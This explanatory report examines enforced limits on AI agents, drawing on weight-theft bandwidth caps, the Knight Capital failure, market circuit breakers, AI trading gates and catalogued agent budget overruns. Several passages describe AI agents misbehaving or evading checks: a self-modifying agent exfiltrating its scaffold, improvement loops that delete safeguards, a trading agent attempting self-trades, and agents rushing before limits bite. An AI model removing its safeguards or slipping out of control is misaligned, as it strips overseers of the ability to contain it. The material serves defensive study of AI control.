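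Another way to tighten the limit is to compress legitimate traffic. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a datacenter, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. They then use language models to compress a large collection of chatbot conversations, and their best method reduces the text to about 9% of its original size without losing a word. If all outgoing traffic were text like this, a company could cut an allowance of 10 gigabytes a day to 0.9 gigabytes, and a terabyte would take about three years to leave.

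This advantage depends on the weights being harder to compress than the text. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, find that a thief who compresses the weights could steal them in days instead of months, so a defender should base the limit on the compressed size. They still count strict upload limits among the simplest and most effective defenses.

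Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also tried a far narrower channel. A small model outside the protected system drafts an answer, sends a large model inside yes-or-no questions about it, and revises the answer after each one-bit reply. If only 10 bits could leave the system per problem, a thief would need 800 billion problems to extract a terabyte.

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the small model and Opus 4.5 as the large one, and tested them on problems that Haiku had failed and a larger model had solved. After 10 replies from Opus, Haiku solved between 23% and 72% of these problems on the easier benchmarks and between 7% and 38% on the harder ones. But Haiku improved almost as much when it answered its own questions. Opus's replies added at most nine percentage points on any of the eight benchmarks, and on two of them Haiku did slightly better without the replies. Most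 of the gain therefore came from Haiku reconsidering its own answers. The channel is extremely secure against the theft of weights, but so far it conveys little of the larger model's extra ability.

### When a few bytes are enough

All these defenses rely on the attacker needing to move a lot of data. A standard encryption key is 32 bytes long, so an allowance of 10 gigabytes a day has room for more than 300 million of them. No bandwidth limit that lets a company serve its customers could stop a key from leaving. The company has to control who can read the key, or keep it in hardware that uses it without revealing it.

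The weights of a self-modifying agent's model may fill a terabyte, but its scaffold might take up only five megabytes. A limit of 10 gigabytes a day on outgoing data could delay the theft of the weights for months, but the agent could send out its scaffold in 43 seconds. If the agent runs on a model that anyone can rent, it would need only a copy of the scaffold to start again on another company's servers.

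## Knight Capital in 2012: a position limit that stopped nothing

Ordinary maintenance can break a limit even when nobody attacks it and no program rewrites itself. On the morning of August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital mistakenly traded billions of dollars' worth of shares in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm.

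### The counter that moved

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its router, a program called SMARS, filled each customer's order, known as a parent order, by sending smaller child orders to the exchanges. An order for 1,000 shares might become ten child orders for 100 shares each. An old function of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once that order was filled.

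The fault developed over nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was full.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would open on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.
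4. In late July, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no rule that a second person must check the work.
5. On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for customers whose orders were already full.

Knight's engineers then made the problem worse by returning to the old code, which was safe only as long as no order carried the flag. While the router was still trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and flagged orders started Power Peg there too. The operators of a self-modifying agent would probably try the same remedy, since returning to the previous version is standard after a bad update.

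The faulty code processed 212 customer orders and made over 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Knight's own buying helped to raise the prices it paid, so the harm per trade varied.

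### The safeguards that did not act

Knight checked orders for errors before they reached the router, but the 212 customer orders were legitimate, and the router then mishandled them. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Another part of its system registered that the parent orders had been filled but didn't pass this information to the router.

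The $2 million limit was better placed. It applied to the 33 Account, which held trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an unfilled customer order, so nearly every mistaken trade ended up there. At that morning's average pace of about $2.5 million a second, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. But the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders, so passing it had no effect on trading.

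Knight relied on people to notice when a position exceeded its limit. Its main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions after the trades had happened. It raised no alarms and didn't display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. In heavy trading, it also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. Senior staff still saw a large position growing in the 33 Account when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account collected trades from several sources.

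Knight also had a price cap, which kept each order within 9.5% of the best market price at the time the router received the parent order. The cap did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, which included the 212 orders. Even if it had applied, it would have limited the price of each trade, not the number of trades.

The earliest warning came at 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began e-mailing a group of employees. By the opening, it had sent 97 e-mails that named the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

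One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses or profits passed a set limit, but the firm had never given the router a similar control.

### Checking before the order leaves

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident. Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, and all its requirements were in force by the end of November 2011. As the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains, a broker must:

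- reject any order that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a preset credit or capital threshold;
- reject orders that appear to be mistakes, because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate others;
- keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, with narrow exceptions;
- review the checks at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them.

The checks must be automatic and must happen before the order reaches the market. To show why, the SEC imagined a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

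In general, suppose a position grows by *v* dollars a second and trading stops *d* seconds after it reaches a limit of *L*. The final position is

*L* + *vd*.

A check before each order makes *d* zero. With a monitor, *d* includes the time people need to notice the breach, understand it and find the right switch. The table applies the formula to Knight's $2 million limit, assuming for simplicity that the position grew steadily and that losses were proportional to it.

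| Delay after reaching the limit | Final position | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $140,000 |
| 1 second | $4.5 million | $310,000 |
| 1 minute | $150 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

Even a team that stopped the router within a minute would have lost about 75 times as much as an automatic check would have allowed. Market-wide trading halts also act late, because they respond to prices that have already moved.

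A check made before each order is sent can still fail if it counts only completed trades. Some firms asked the SEC to let them count this way, but it refused because a fast program can send far more orders than the limit allows before the first trades are reported. Knight's position limits had this gap, as they left out orders that were still waiting to trade. Counting every order in full reserves room for it under the limit, but penalizes strategies that cancel most of their orders. The SEC therefore lets a broker discount waiting orders according to how many are likely to trade, provided the broker keeps checking its model's accuracy. The discount weakens the guarantee. If a broker assumes that one order in ten will trade, a $1 million limit admits $10 million of orders, and a fault that makes all of them trade will produce trades worth ten times the limit.

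The rule also lets a broker split a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 for each of five exchanges, but the broker may not raise one exchange's portion because another's is unused. This prevents the same allowance from being used twice when each exchange's orders are counted separately.

Knight had reviewed its controls against the rule and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading, and it had responded with fixes for that particular mistake. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings but agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

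European regulators have since asked for a control similar to Power Peg's lost counter. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the size of the parent order, because a limit on each child order can't stop a loop. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the EU's trading rules that Britain has kept, also requires a budget. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

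### Limits on AI traders

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of check on AI agents in a simulated stock market. A gate examined each order before it reached the market, and a detector looked for suspicious patterns afterward. A gate that limits only the size of each order would reject an order for 60 units but accept six orders for 10 units each at the same price. Adding a cap on the total quantity of waiting orders closed that gap.

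Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as a market maker (a trader who offers both to buy and to sell), traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions when it had no gate and no reminder about conduct. It never did so with the gate, which also reduced the amount it both bought and sold by about 15%. Most of this reduction probably came from other rules, since the cap on the total caused only 9 of the 89 rejections.

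By blocking every order that would have made the agent trade with itself, the gate also kept the detector from raising alerts, although Sonnet attempted such orders 16 times. Nandi and colleagues therefore warn that an absence of alerts does not show that an agent complies with the rules. An operator who wants to know how an agent is changing should record refused actions as well as completed ones.

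Many AI trading systems still lack an enforced limit. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 26 systems for trading options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. Of the 22 that could place orders, only 10 enforced a limit outside the AI model before an order went out. The server that the broker Webull provides for agents closely resembles Knight's 33 Account. Its code includes limits on the value and quantity of orders, but neither of the functions that validate option orders calls them. A reviewer could therefore find limits in the code that never apply to an agent's option orders.

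An enforced cap on size may also not be enough for options. In one of Wang and Saxena's examples, a trader sells one option and buys another as protection, and can lose at most $400 per contract. If an agent leaves out the protective purchase, the possible loss rises to $9,900, though the trade still involves one contract. For some other options, the possible loss is unlimited. Brokers can calculate the worst loss before they accept an order, but only 4 of the 22 systems did so and enforced the result.

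### Retesting after an edit

Knight's programmers had a sensible reason to move the counter in 2005, and nothing suggests that they meant to weaken a limit. A test of the counter alone might well have passed, because the counter could still count shares. Only a test that ran Power Peg until an order was filled, and checked that it then stopped, would have exposed the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight could have caught the fault if it had had a written rule requiring such a retest.

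A self-modifying agent could make the same mistake while tidying its code. If it replaces the tool that sends refunds, for example, the new tool may bypass the function that counts them. Before adopting a patch, its operators could connect the new version to a dummy payment service with a limit of three refunds, attempt a fourth by every available route, and confirm that the service rejects each attempt. An enforcement layer outside the scaffold makes this test easier because there are fewer routes to try, but the operators can still break that layer with an update of their own.

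ESMA expects firms to retest their controls after any major change to the algorithm that contains them, and after any incident that suggests the controls have stopped working. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. For an agent that adopts several patches a day, the safest policy is to test the limits after each patch, however minor it seems.

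Ordinary tests may not be enough, however. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports on 96 runs in which GPT-4o repeatedly improved a piece of code. Automatic security scanners missed cases where it had deleted protective checks, because the remaining code matched none of their patterns for dangerous code. The paper proposes marking the security-critical parts in advance and verifying that each revision preserves them.

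Tests of behavior can also miss the loss of a safeguard if another safeguard still prevents the harm. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) gave AI agents four overlapping written safeguards, such as a rule to check who owns a password before using it, then removed them one at a time and recorded which deletions a verifier would accept. In one run, the verifier approved three deletions in a row without detecting any new harm. The resulting agent misused passwords in 2.5% of trials with its original model, but in 57.5% with a weaker one.

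Knight's missing counter stayed hidden in a similar way. It did no damage for seven years because nothing started Power Peg, until a change elsewhere removed that protection. To find such gaps, So and colleagues recommend testing an agent with each safeguard disabled in turn. Alternatively, they recommend preventing the agent from editing the safeguards at all. The researchers proposed the deletions themselves in most of their experiments, so the results show which deletions a verifier would allow but don't measure how often an agent would attempt them.

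Testing an agent's performance more thoroughly can make it more likely to lose a safeguard. When one safeguard reduced task success by about 15 percentage points, a verifier that required a statistically significant improvement on 20 tasks kept the safeguard in place for all six agents. With 40 tasks, all six lost it, because the larger test was better at detecting that the agents performed better without the safeguard, so the verifier approved its deletion.

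### Where the comparison fails

People, rather than the software itself, made both of the critical changes to Knight's code, seven years apart, and overlooked the eighth server. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) classifies the case as a robustness failure with no attacker. A second technician or a single retest would probably have prevented it, since nothing in the system was acting to defeat those checks.

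A self-modifying agent changes its code far more often than Knight did. The 2005 edit broke Knight's counter by accident, but an improvement loop may keep a patch because it breaks a safeguard, as *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns. If the agent can also keep trying patches until one passes the retest, a pass is much weaker evidence that the limit works than it would have been at Knight.

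Knight's router was also easier to contain once it malfunctioned, because it repeated one mistake through one channel. A capital threshold on that channel would have stopped it even if nobody at the firm remembered Power Peg, but a threshold at one broker would not contain an agent that could trade through another.

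## Stock market trading halts in China and the United States

Knight Capital's limit failed because nothing linked it to the router, but stock exchanges have limits that do take effect. A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in all shares when an index of their prices falls by a set percentage. Traders know the percentage in advance and can watch the market approach it, which may change how they behave. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, when many people blamed it for making a crash worse. The United States has used one since 1988.

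### How the halts work

American exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% on a single day in October 1987. The current rules measure falls in the S&P 500, a broader index, from the previous day's close. A 7% fall halts trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Each of the shorter halts can happen only once a day, and neither can start at or after 3:25 p.m. When the SEC made these rules permanent in 2022, the exchanges agreed to review them after any fall of 5% or more, even if it didn't trigger a halt.

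The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote at the SEC's request, describes how a halt happens. A central system receives a new index value every second. When the value crosses a threshold, the system alerts the exchanges, and each one halts the shares it lists. In March 2020, this process stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities. Futures on the S&P 500, which are contracts whose value follows the index, trade on a separate exchange in Chicago that did not receive the automatic message. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and manually stopped trading about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime.

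China's circuit breaker was tied to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, which had fallen 45% between June and August 2015. A 5% move in either direction halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that on January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% threshold at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. The paper gives the January 7 times as 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so the market was open for only about a minute between the two halts. Regulators suspended the rule starting the next day.

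Many exchanges also limit price moves in single stocks. In the US, trading in a stock pauses if its price moves too far from its level over the previous five minutes. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that over 28% of stocks on the two main American exchanges had such a pause in March 2020, compared with 1.4% in January. China caps the daily movement of most shares at 10% but lets trading continue within that range. Because market-wide halts are rare, most research on how traders behave near a limit has used single stocks or futures. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found the results inconsistent, partly because the rules differ so much between exchanges.

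### Why a halt might cause itself

Suppose a fund wants to sell 10,000 shares in an afternoon. It would normally sell them gradually, because a large order pushes the price down. But if the index has fallen 6% and a halt at 7% looks likely, the fund may sell everything immediately to avoid getting stuck with the shares. Economists call it the magnet effect when many funds do this and their sales push the decline to 7%, causing a halt that might not have happened otherwise.

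Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed with a mathematical model how a halt could make prices more volatile by leading traders to act too early. He assumed that some people had to trade for reasons outside the model. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reached a similar result without that assumption, in a market where everyone has the same information and nobody panics. Their investors disagree only about how fast the economy will grow. The argument goes as follows:

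1. Optimistic investors borrow money to buy extra shares. While the market is open, they can sell some if prices fall.
2. During a halt they can't sell, so a further fall could leave them unable to repay their loans. They therefore want to be free of debt before the market closes.
3. To repay their loans, they have to sell shares to the pessimists.
4. The pessimists will put all their money into shares only at a price that they consider fair. The price at the halt therefore falls to the pessimists' valuation, even if they own little of the market's wealth.
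5. Investors foresee this and start selling before the threshold, so each piece of bad news lowers the price more than it would without a breaker.

If optimists own a share *w* of the wealth and value the stock at *V*<sub>o</sub>, while pessimists value it at *V*<sub>p</sub>, the price without a breaker is

*S* = 1 / (*w*/*V*<sub>o</sub> + (1 − *w*)/*V*<sub>p</sub>).

At a halt, the price is the pessimists' valuation, *V*<sub>p</sub>. Suppose optimists own 90% of the wealth and value the stock at $100, while pessimists value it at $98. The normal price is $99.80, and the price at a halt is $98, a fall of 1.8% without any bad news. If each group owned half the wealth, the fall would be only 1%. The effect is therefore strongest when pessimists are a small minority, which Chen and his coauthors call surprising.

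In the model's main example, the breaker trips at 5% and the stock's normal volatility is about 3% a day. Volatility at the threshold reaches 6% a quarter of the way through the day, but only 4.5% three-quarters of the way through, because a halt would then keep investors from trading for less time. A halt in the model always lasts until the end of the day, as China's did at 7%, so a 15-minute halt should pull prices toward the threshold less strongly.

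The breaker also has benefits in the model. It makes very large price swings within a day less likely and protects investors with mistaken beliefs from losing more money. Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, adds that in practice a halt gives buyers time to reconsider and gives clearing houses, which guarantee that traders pay what they owe, time to collect money from those with losses. A halt might also interrupt a market run, in which investors sell because they expect others to sell. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare a market run to a bank run.

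Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) tested the theory on S&P 500 futures in the published version of the Dark Side paper. The data ran from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market moved closer to a threshold, trading volume rose, sharp falls became more likely, and volatility rose at an increasing rate. The theory predicts this pattern, but the market comes close to a 7% fall only on very bad days, when trading would be volatile anyway, so the pattern alone can't show that the threshold caused it.

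### Evidence from China

Jian and his coauthors made a better comparison, using second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures from the four days with the breaker and from a period without one in which the index also moved far enough to have caused a halt. They tested for several forms of the magnet effect. As the index approached the threshold, there was little change in ordinary volatility or in the chance that the next price change would be a fall. But the chance of a jump, a sudden move too large to count as ordinary volatility, rose significantly. In the period without a breaker, the distance to the same threshold had no significant effect on jumps.

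They also found that demand for immediate trades rose before a halt while the supply of offers to trade did not, which supports the explanation that traders were rushing. The study is limited because its thousands of price records come from just two crashes. The breaker existed for only four days and tripped on two of them.

*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (Wong, Kong and Li, 2020) also found that prices accelerated toward the threshold. The paper studied a small group of stocks that rose to their daily price ceilings while the rest of the market collapsed. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of a halt. One limit can therefore affect how traders behave near another. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the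 halts failed to stabilize the market, added volatility and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

### The American halts of March 2020

The US market-wide circuit breaker (MWCB) tripped four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The table uses the MWCB Working Group's figures, with falls measured from the previous day's close.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at close |
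|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The market never reached the 13% threshold. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm, and found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index kept falling after each halt and settled at a level unrelated to either threshold. That is weak evidence about the 7% threshold, because the magnet effect concerns what traders do before a halt. March 11 is more informative, since the index fell 6.07% and then reversed without reaching 7%.

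In 2022, the World Federation of Exchanges published a study of stocks near the cutoff for membership of the S&P 500. On average, returns stabilized and selling pressure eased after trading halts. Before the halts, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading rather than rush to trade. The Federation represents exchanges, which design and operate the circuit breakers, so it has an interest in finding that they work. But the study also found that firms offering to buy and sell became more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a pause in a single stock.

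A comparison of trading before and after a halt can't show what would have happened without one. The US central bank cut interest rates to nearly zero the day before the third halt and announced emergency lending the day before the fourth, and both measures may have calmed investors. Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group. They found that the halts increased volatility immediately after trading resumed and widened the gap between the prices at which traders offered to buy and sell. But the halts increased trading volume too, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most. Li and Yao concluded that the breakers helped to stabilize the market despite the initial disruption. Their results are compatible with the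 Federation's if that disruption was brief.

Researchers still disagree about whether traders rushed to sell before the halts. Kodres, writing soon afterward, thought that prices had accelerated toward the threshold. Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine halts in six countries that month. They found the same acceleration, but also found that trading volume fell before most of the halts. A rush to sell should have raised volume. Buyers may instead have withdrawn, so that fewer sales were enough to move the price.

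The American halts are also a poor test of the theory. Three of the four came within six minutes of the market opening, after futures had fallen to their own limit overnight. On March 16, the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, before most of its stocks had started trading. Only on March 18 did traders have a long time to watch the index approach the threshold.

### Why the outcomes differed

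China's thresholds were closer together than those in the US. After the halt at 5%, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to do it as soon as trading resumed. In the US, the second threshold was six points beyond the first and would have stopped trading for only 15 minutes.

An earlier US halt suggests that this difference matters more than which country the market is in. In October 1997, falls of 350 and 550 points in the Dow triggered US trading halts, but by then those falls amounted to only about 4.5% and 7.2%. The table compares that day with the later halts.

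| Event | First halt | Next threshold | Effect of the next halt | Trading time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 27, 1997 | 4.5% | 7.2% | Closed for the day | 24 minutes |
| China, January 4, 2016 | 5% | 7% | Closed for the day | About 6 minutes |
| China, January 7, 2016 | 5% | 7% | Closed for the day | About 1 minute |
| US, March 2020 (four halts) | 7% | 13% | 15-minute pause | Never reached |

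After 1997, the American exchanges concluded that the low thresholds, the small gap between them and the risk of an early closure might have added to the selling. They raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. In May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% within minutes without triggering a halt, and regulators afterwards adopted the present levels.

A threshold also has to suit the market's normal movements. Hui Chen, one of the paper's authors, told Vereckey that China should have set wider limits than the US because its market is more volatile. A fixed threshold also becomes tighter in effect when volatility rises. In the first three weeks of February 2020, the S&P 500 moved by an average of 0.7% a day, so a 7% fall was ten times the average. By the first week of March, the average was 3.3%, and a 7% fall was only about twice that. Chen saw no obvious sign that the market was malfunctioning before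 the halts that month, and thinks it might have managed without them. He suggests that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on prices alone.

Jian and his coauthors argue that the new rule is the most likely explanation for China's crashes, because there was no major economic news on those four days. But the evidence does not prove that the breaker caused the crashes. Chinese traders also had no experience of halts, while American firms had practiced for them in regular tests.

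### Halts for AI traders

Central banks are now considering whether AI trading will need limits of its own. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. But she warned that this could change quickly, and that agents responding to the same event in similar ways could amplify volatility in a crisis.

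The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks, on simulations of AI traders. They want to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, in which traders copy or match one another's behavior. Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown, but she did not propose a rule.

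The simulations could also test whether AI traders produce a magnet effect. If many of them run on the same model and see the same threshold, they may all sell at the same distance from it. Research on ordinary trading programs gives some reason for concern. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality in High Frequency Markets* (Gillet, Ligot and Veryzhenko, 2024) found that high-frequency traders, which use fast automated programs, stopped offering to both buy and sell, and traded more aggressively in the direction the market was already moving. *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) found that prices of S&P 500 futures tended to overshoot when economic news set off brief automatic halts.

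### Agents that can see their allowance

None of these studies tested an AI agent with a budget, so we can only infer how far their findings apply to one. The findings are relevant only if the agent tracks its budget and takes it into account.

Traders hurry because other people's sales may cause a halt before they can act. No one else can use up an agent's own budget of 200 refunds, so the agent gains nothing by issuing the last refund today instead of tomorrow. But if ten sub-agents share 100 paid calls and each could make good use of 20, one that waits may find none left. Each therefore has a reason to make its calls early, including some that it may turn out not to need. Agent libOS allows this because the children's limits can add up to more than their parent's budget. Giving each sub-agent a fixed share would remove the race, but some calls might go unused.

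A circuit breaker could make even a single agent hurry. Suppose an agent that updates a website has to stop if 5% of page requests fail, and it has three changes left when failures reach 4%. Normally it would make one change at a time and check the result, but if it expects a halt, it may make all three at once. If one of them is faulty, the rush could itself cause the halt.

Rushing may make the agent more likely to reach its limit, but it does not raise the worst-case loss if the enforcement layer checks each action in advance. If a halt takes effect only after a delay, rushing also raises the worst-case loss. With a threshold of $1,000 and a delay of one minute, an agent whose losses speed up from $100 to $300 a minute will lose $1,300 instead of $1,100.

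A self-modifying agent might learn to rush even when no halt is near. If a halt once kept it from finishing a task, it could rewrite its scaffold to make risky changes earlier, and the new version might score higher on its tests because it completes more work. Traders in China may also have learned from the first day of halts. The Chinese index took 132 minutes of trading to reach the 5% threshold on January 4 but only 12 minutes on January 7, though worse news could also explain the difference.

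The closest evidence on whether hiding the allowance would prevent a magnet effect comes from *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, which examined 3,271 pauses in single stocks on two European exchanges. Trading slowed as prices approached the limit, whether or not the exchange had disclosed it. Since neither case showed a magnet effect, the study can't show whether secrecy would remove one. Hiding the allowance would also keep an agent from planning its work to fit, so it might have to stop halfway through a job.

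The American and Chinese halts suggest adjusting the limits instead. An operator could set the first threshold well above the agent's normal activity, make the first pause short, and leave a wide gap before any permanent stop. Records from before the limit existed may not be a reliable guide to how often the agent will reach it. In Chen and his coauthors' model, such records understate how often a breaker will trip, because traders were not yet trying to act before a halt.

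Operators could test for a rush by giving an agent the same tasks many times with the same real budget, but telling it in some runs that 90% of the budget remains and in others that only 10% does. If the agent skips more checks or takes more irreversible actions when told that 10% remains, the visible limit is changing its behavior.

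## Sixty-three budget overruns by AI agents

Telling an agent how much of its budget remains does little if nothing enforces the limit. Many agents have run without a working limit, and their users found out when they were billed. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed overruns across 21 agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, and tests a way to prevent them. The catalog covers agents in general, but a self-modifying agent can run up costs in the same ways.

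### How the catalog was built

Khan, an independent researcher, chose popular agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered a budget setting or had a bug report about runaway spending. He searched their bug reports for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway". He kept 110 of 167 candidate reports, requiring each to give a loss in money or tokens, describe a specific cause, or include a developer's acknowledgment of the problem.

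Of the 110 reports, 63 describe confirmed overruns. In another 28, developers acknowledged that their framework had no working budget. The rest are 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

A second rater, who had not seen the original labels, sorted the reports into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, feature requests and statements by developers. The two raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89.4%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, so Khan uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

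κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, which was about 35%. The result is 0.84, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

That score supports the labels but not directly the count of 63, which comes from a separate grouping that the second rater did not score. Both raters classed 79 reports as bugs.

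The raters agreed much less about causes (kappa 0.44) because many overruns had more than one. The table shows Khan's grouping of all 110 reports, which he calls exploratory.

| Main cause | Reports | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts after a failure | 27 | 12 |
| Missing or incorrect cost figures | 22 | 9 |
| Prompts that keep growing | 13 | 7 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget | 12 | 6 |
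| Sub-agents that multiply the spending | 11 | 6 |
| Settings lost on the way to the model provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

A spend cap would not repair most of these faults, but it would limit the bill from all of them.

The catalog can't show how common overruns are. Khan selected projects partly because they had reported this kind of failure, and he had no count of the agents that ran without trouble. The sample also leaves out closed products such as Cursor and Replit Agent. Reports rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agents in use grew too.

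As a check, he chose 20 other projects by popularity alone and read 186 of their reports. Twelve of the projects had at least one report that seemed to qualify. This suggests that the problem extends beyond the original sample, although only one person coded these reports. The check can't show how common the problem is, because it doesn't account for how many users each project has.

### Loops, images and an expensive observer

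One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because a fault left the agent stuck in a loop of compactions, the step that shortens a long conversation to fit within the model's limits. The developers fixed the fault within two days, but another report of the same kind of loop refers to at least ten more.

In the Mastra framework, the expense came from a component that observes the agent's work. When the agent used many tools, a single call by this observer could take in up to two million tokens, but it would have counted as only one call under a limit on the number of calls.

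Another report, on the popular framework LangChain, describes a program that put an image into a prompt as text. The image became 254,201 tokens, 31 times the model's limit. Both cases show that it is hard to cap the cost of one action when the agent's tools determine what goes into the prompt.

Developers often fixed such faults within a day or two of a report, but Khan found no case in which anyone had fixed one before at least one user paid for an overrun.

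### The $50,000 accounting agent

The largest loss in the catalog is about $2,150, reported by one user of the framework Danswer. An accounting agent at a financial company cost its operator $50,000 in under an hour, more than 20 times as much. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, takes the case second-hand from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultants at Mandiant, but Pogorelec (2026) gives the same total in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

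The agent's job was to resolve discrepancies in the company's accounts. It came across a corrupted null, a marker for a missing value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more paid calls with each attempt. Although nobody had attacked it, the agent had made over 15,000 calls and disrupted live business transactions by the time someone noticed.

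The calls cost an average of about $3.33 each, and the agent made more than four a second. At that pace, a hard cap of $500 would have stopped it after 150 calls, in about 36 seconds. If the company had instead received an alert at $500 and taken ten minutes to respond, the bill would have reached about $8,800.

Churchill recommends checking a spending limit and a rate limit before every paid call, and having agents stop and ask for help when they meet an error they can't resolve. He argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the fault. That may be true of tests that imitate an attacker, but a test with a damaged record might well have exposed it.

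The company had also let the agent write directly to its billing databases. A $500 cap would still have allowed 150 calls, any of which might have led to a harmful change. Churchill suggests that such an agent should only propose corrections, which a person or a second check would apply.

### Alerts and hard caps

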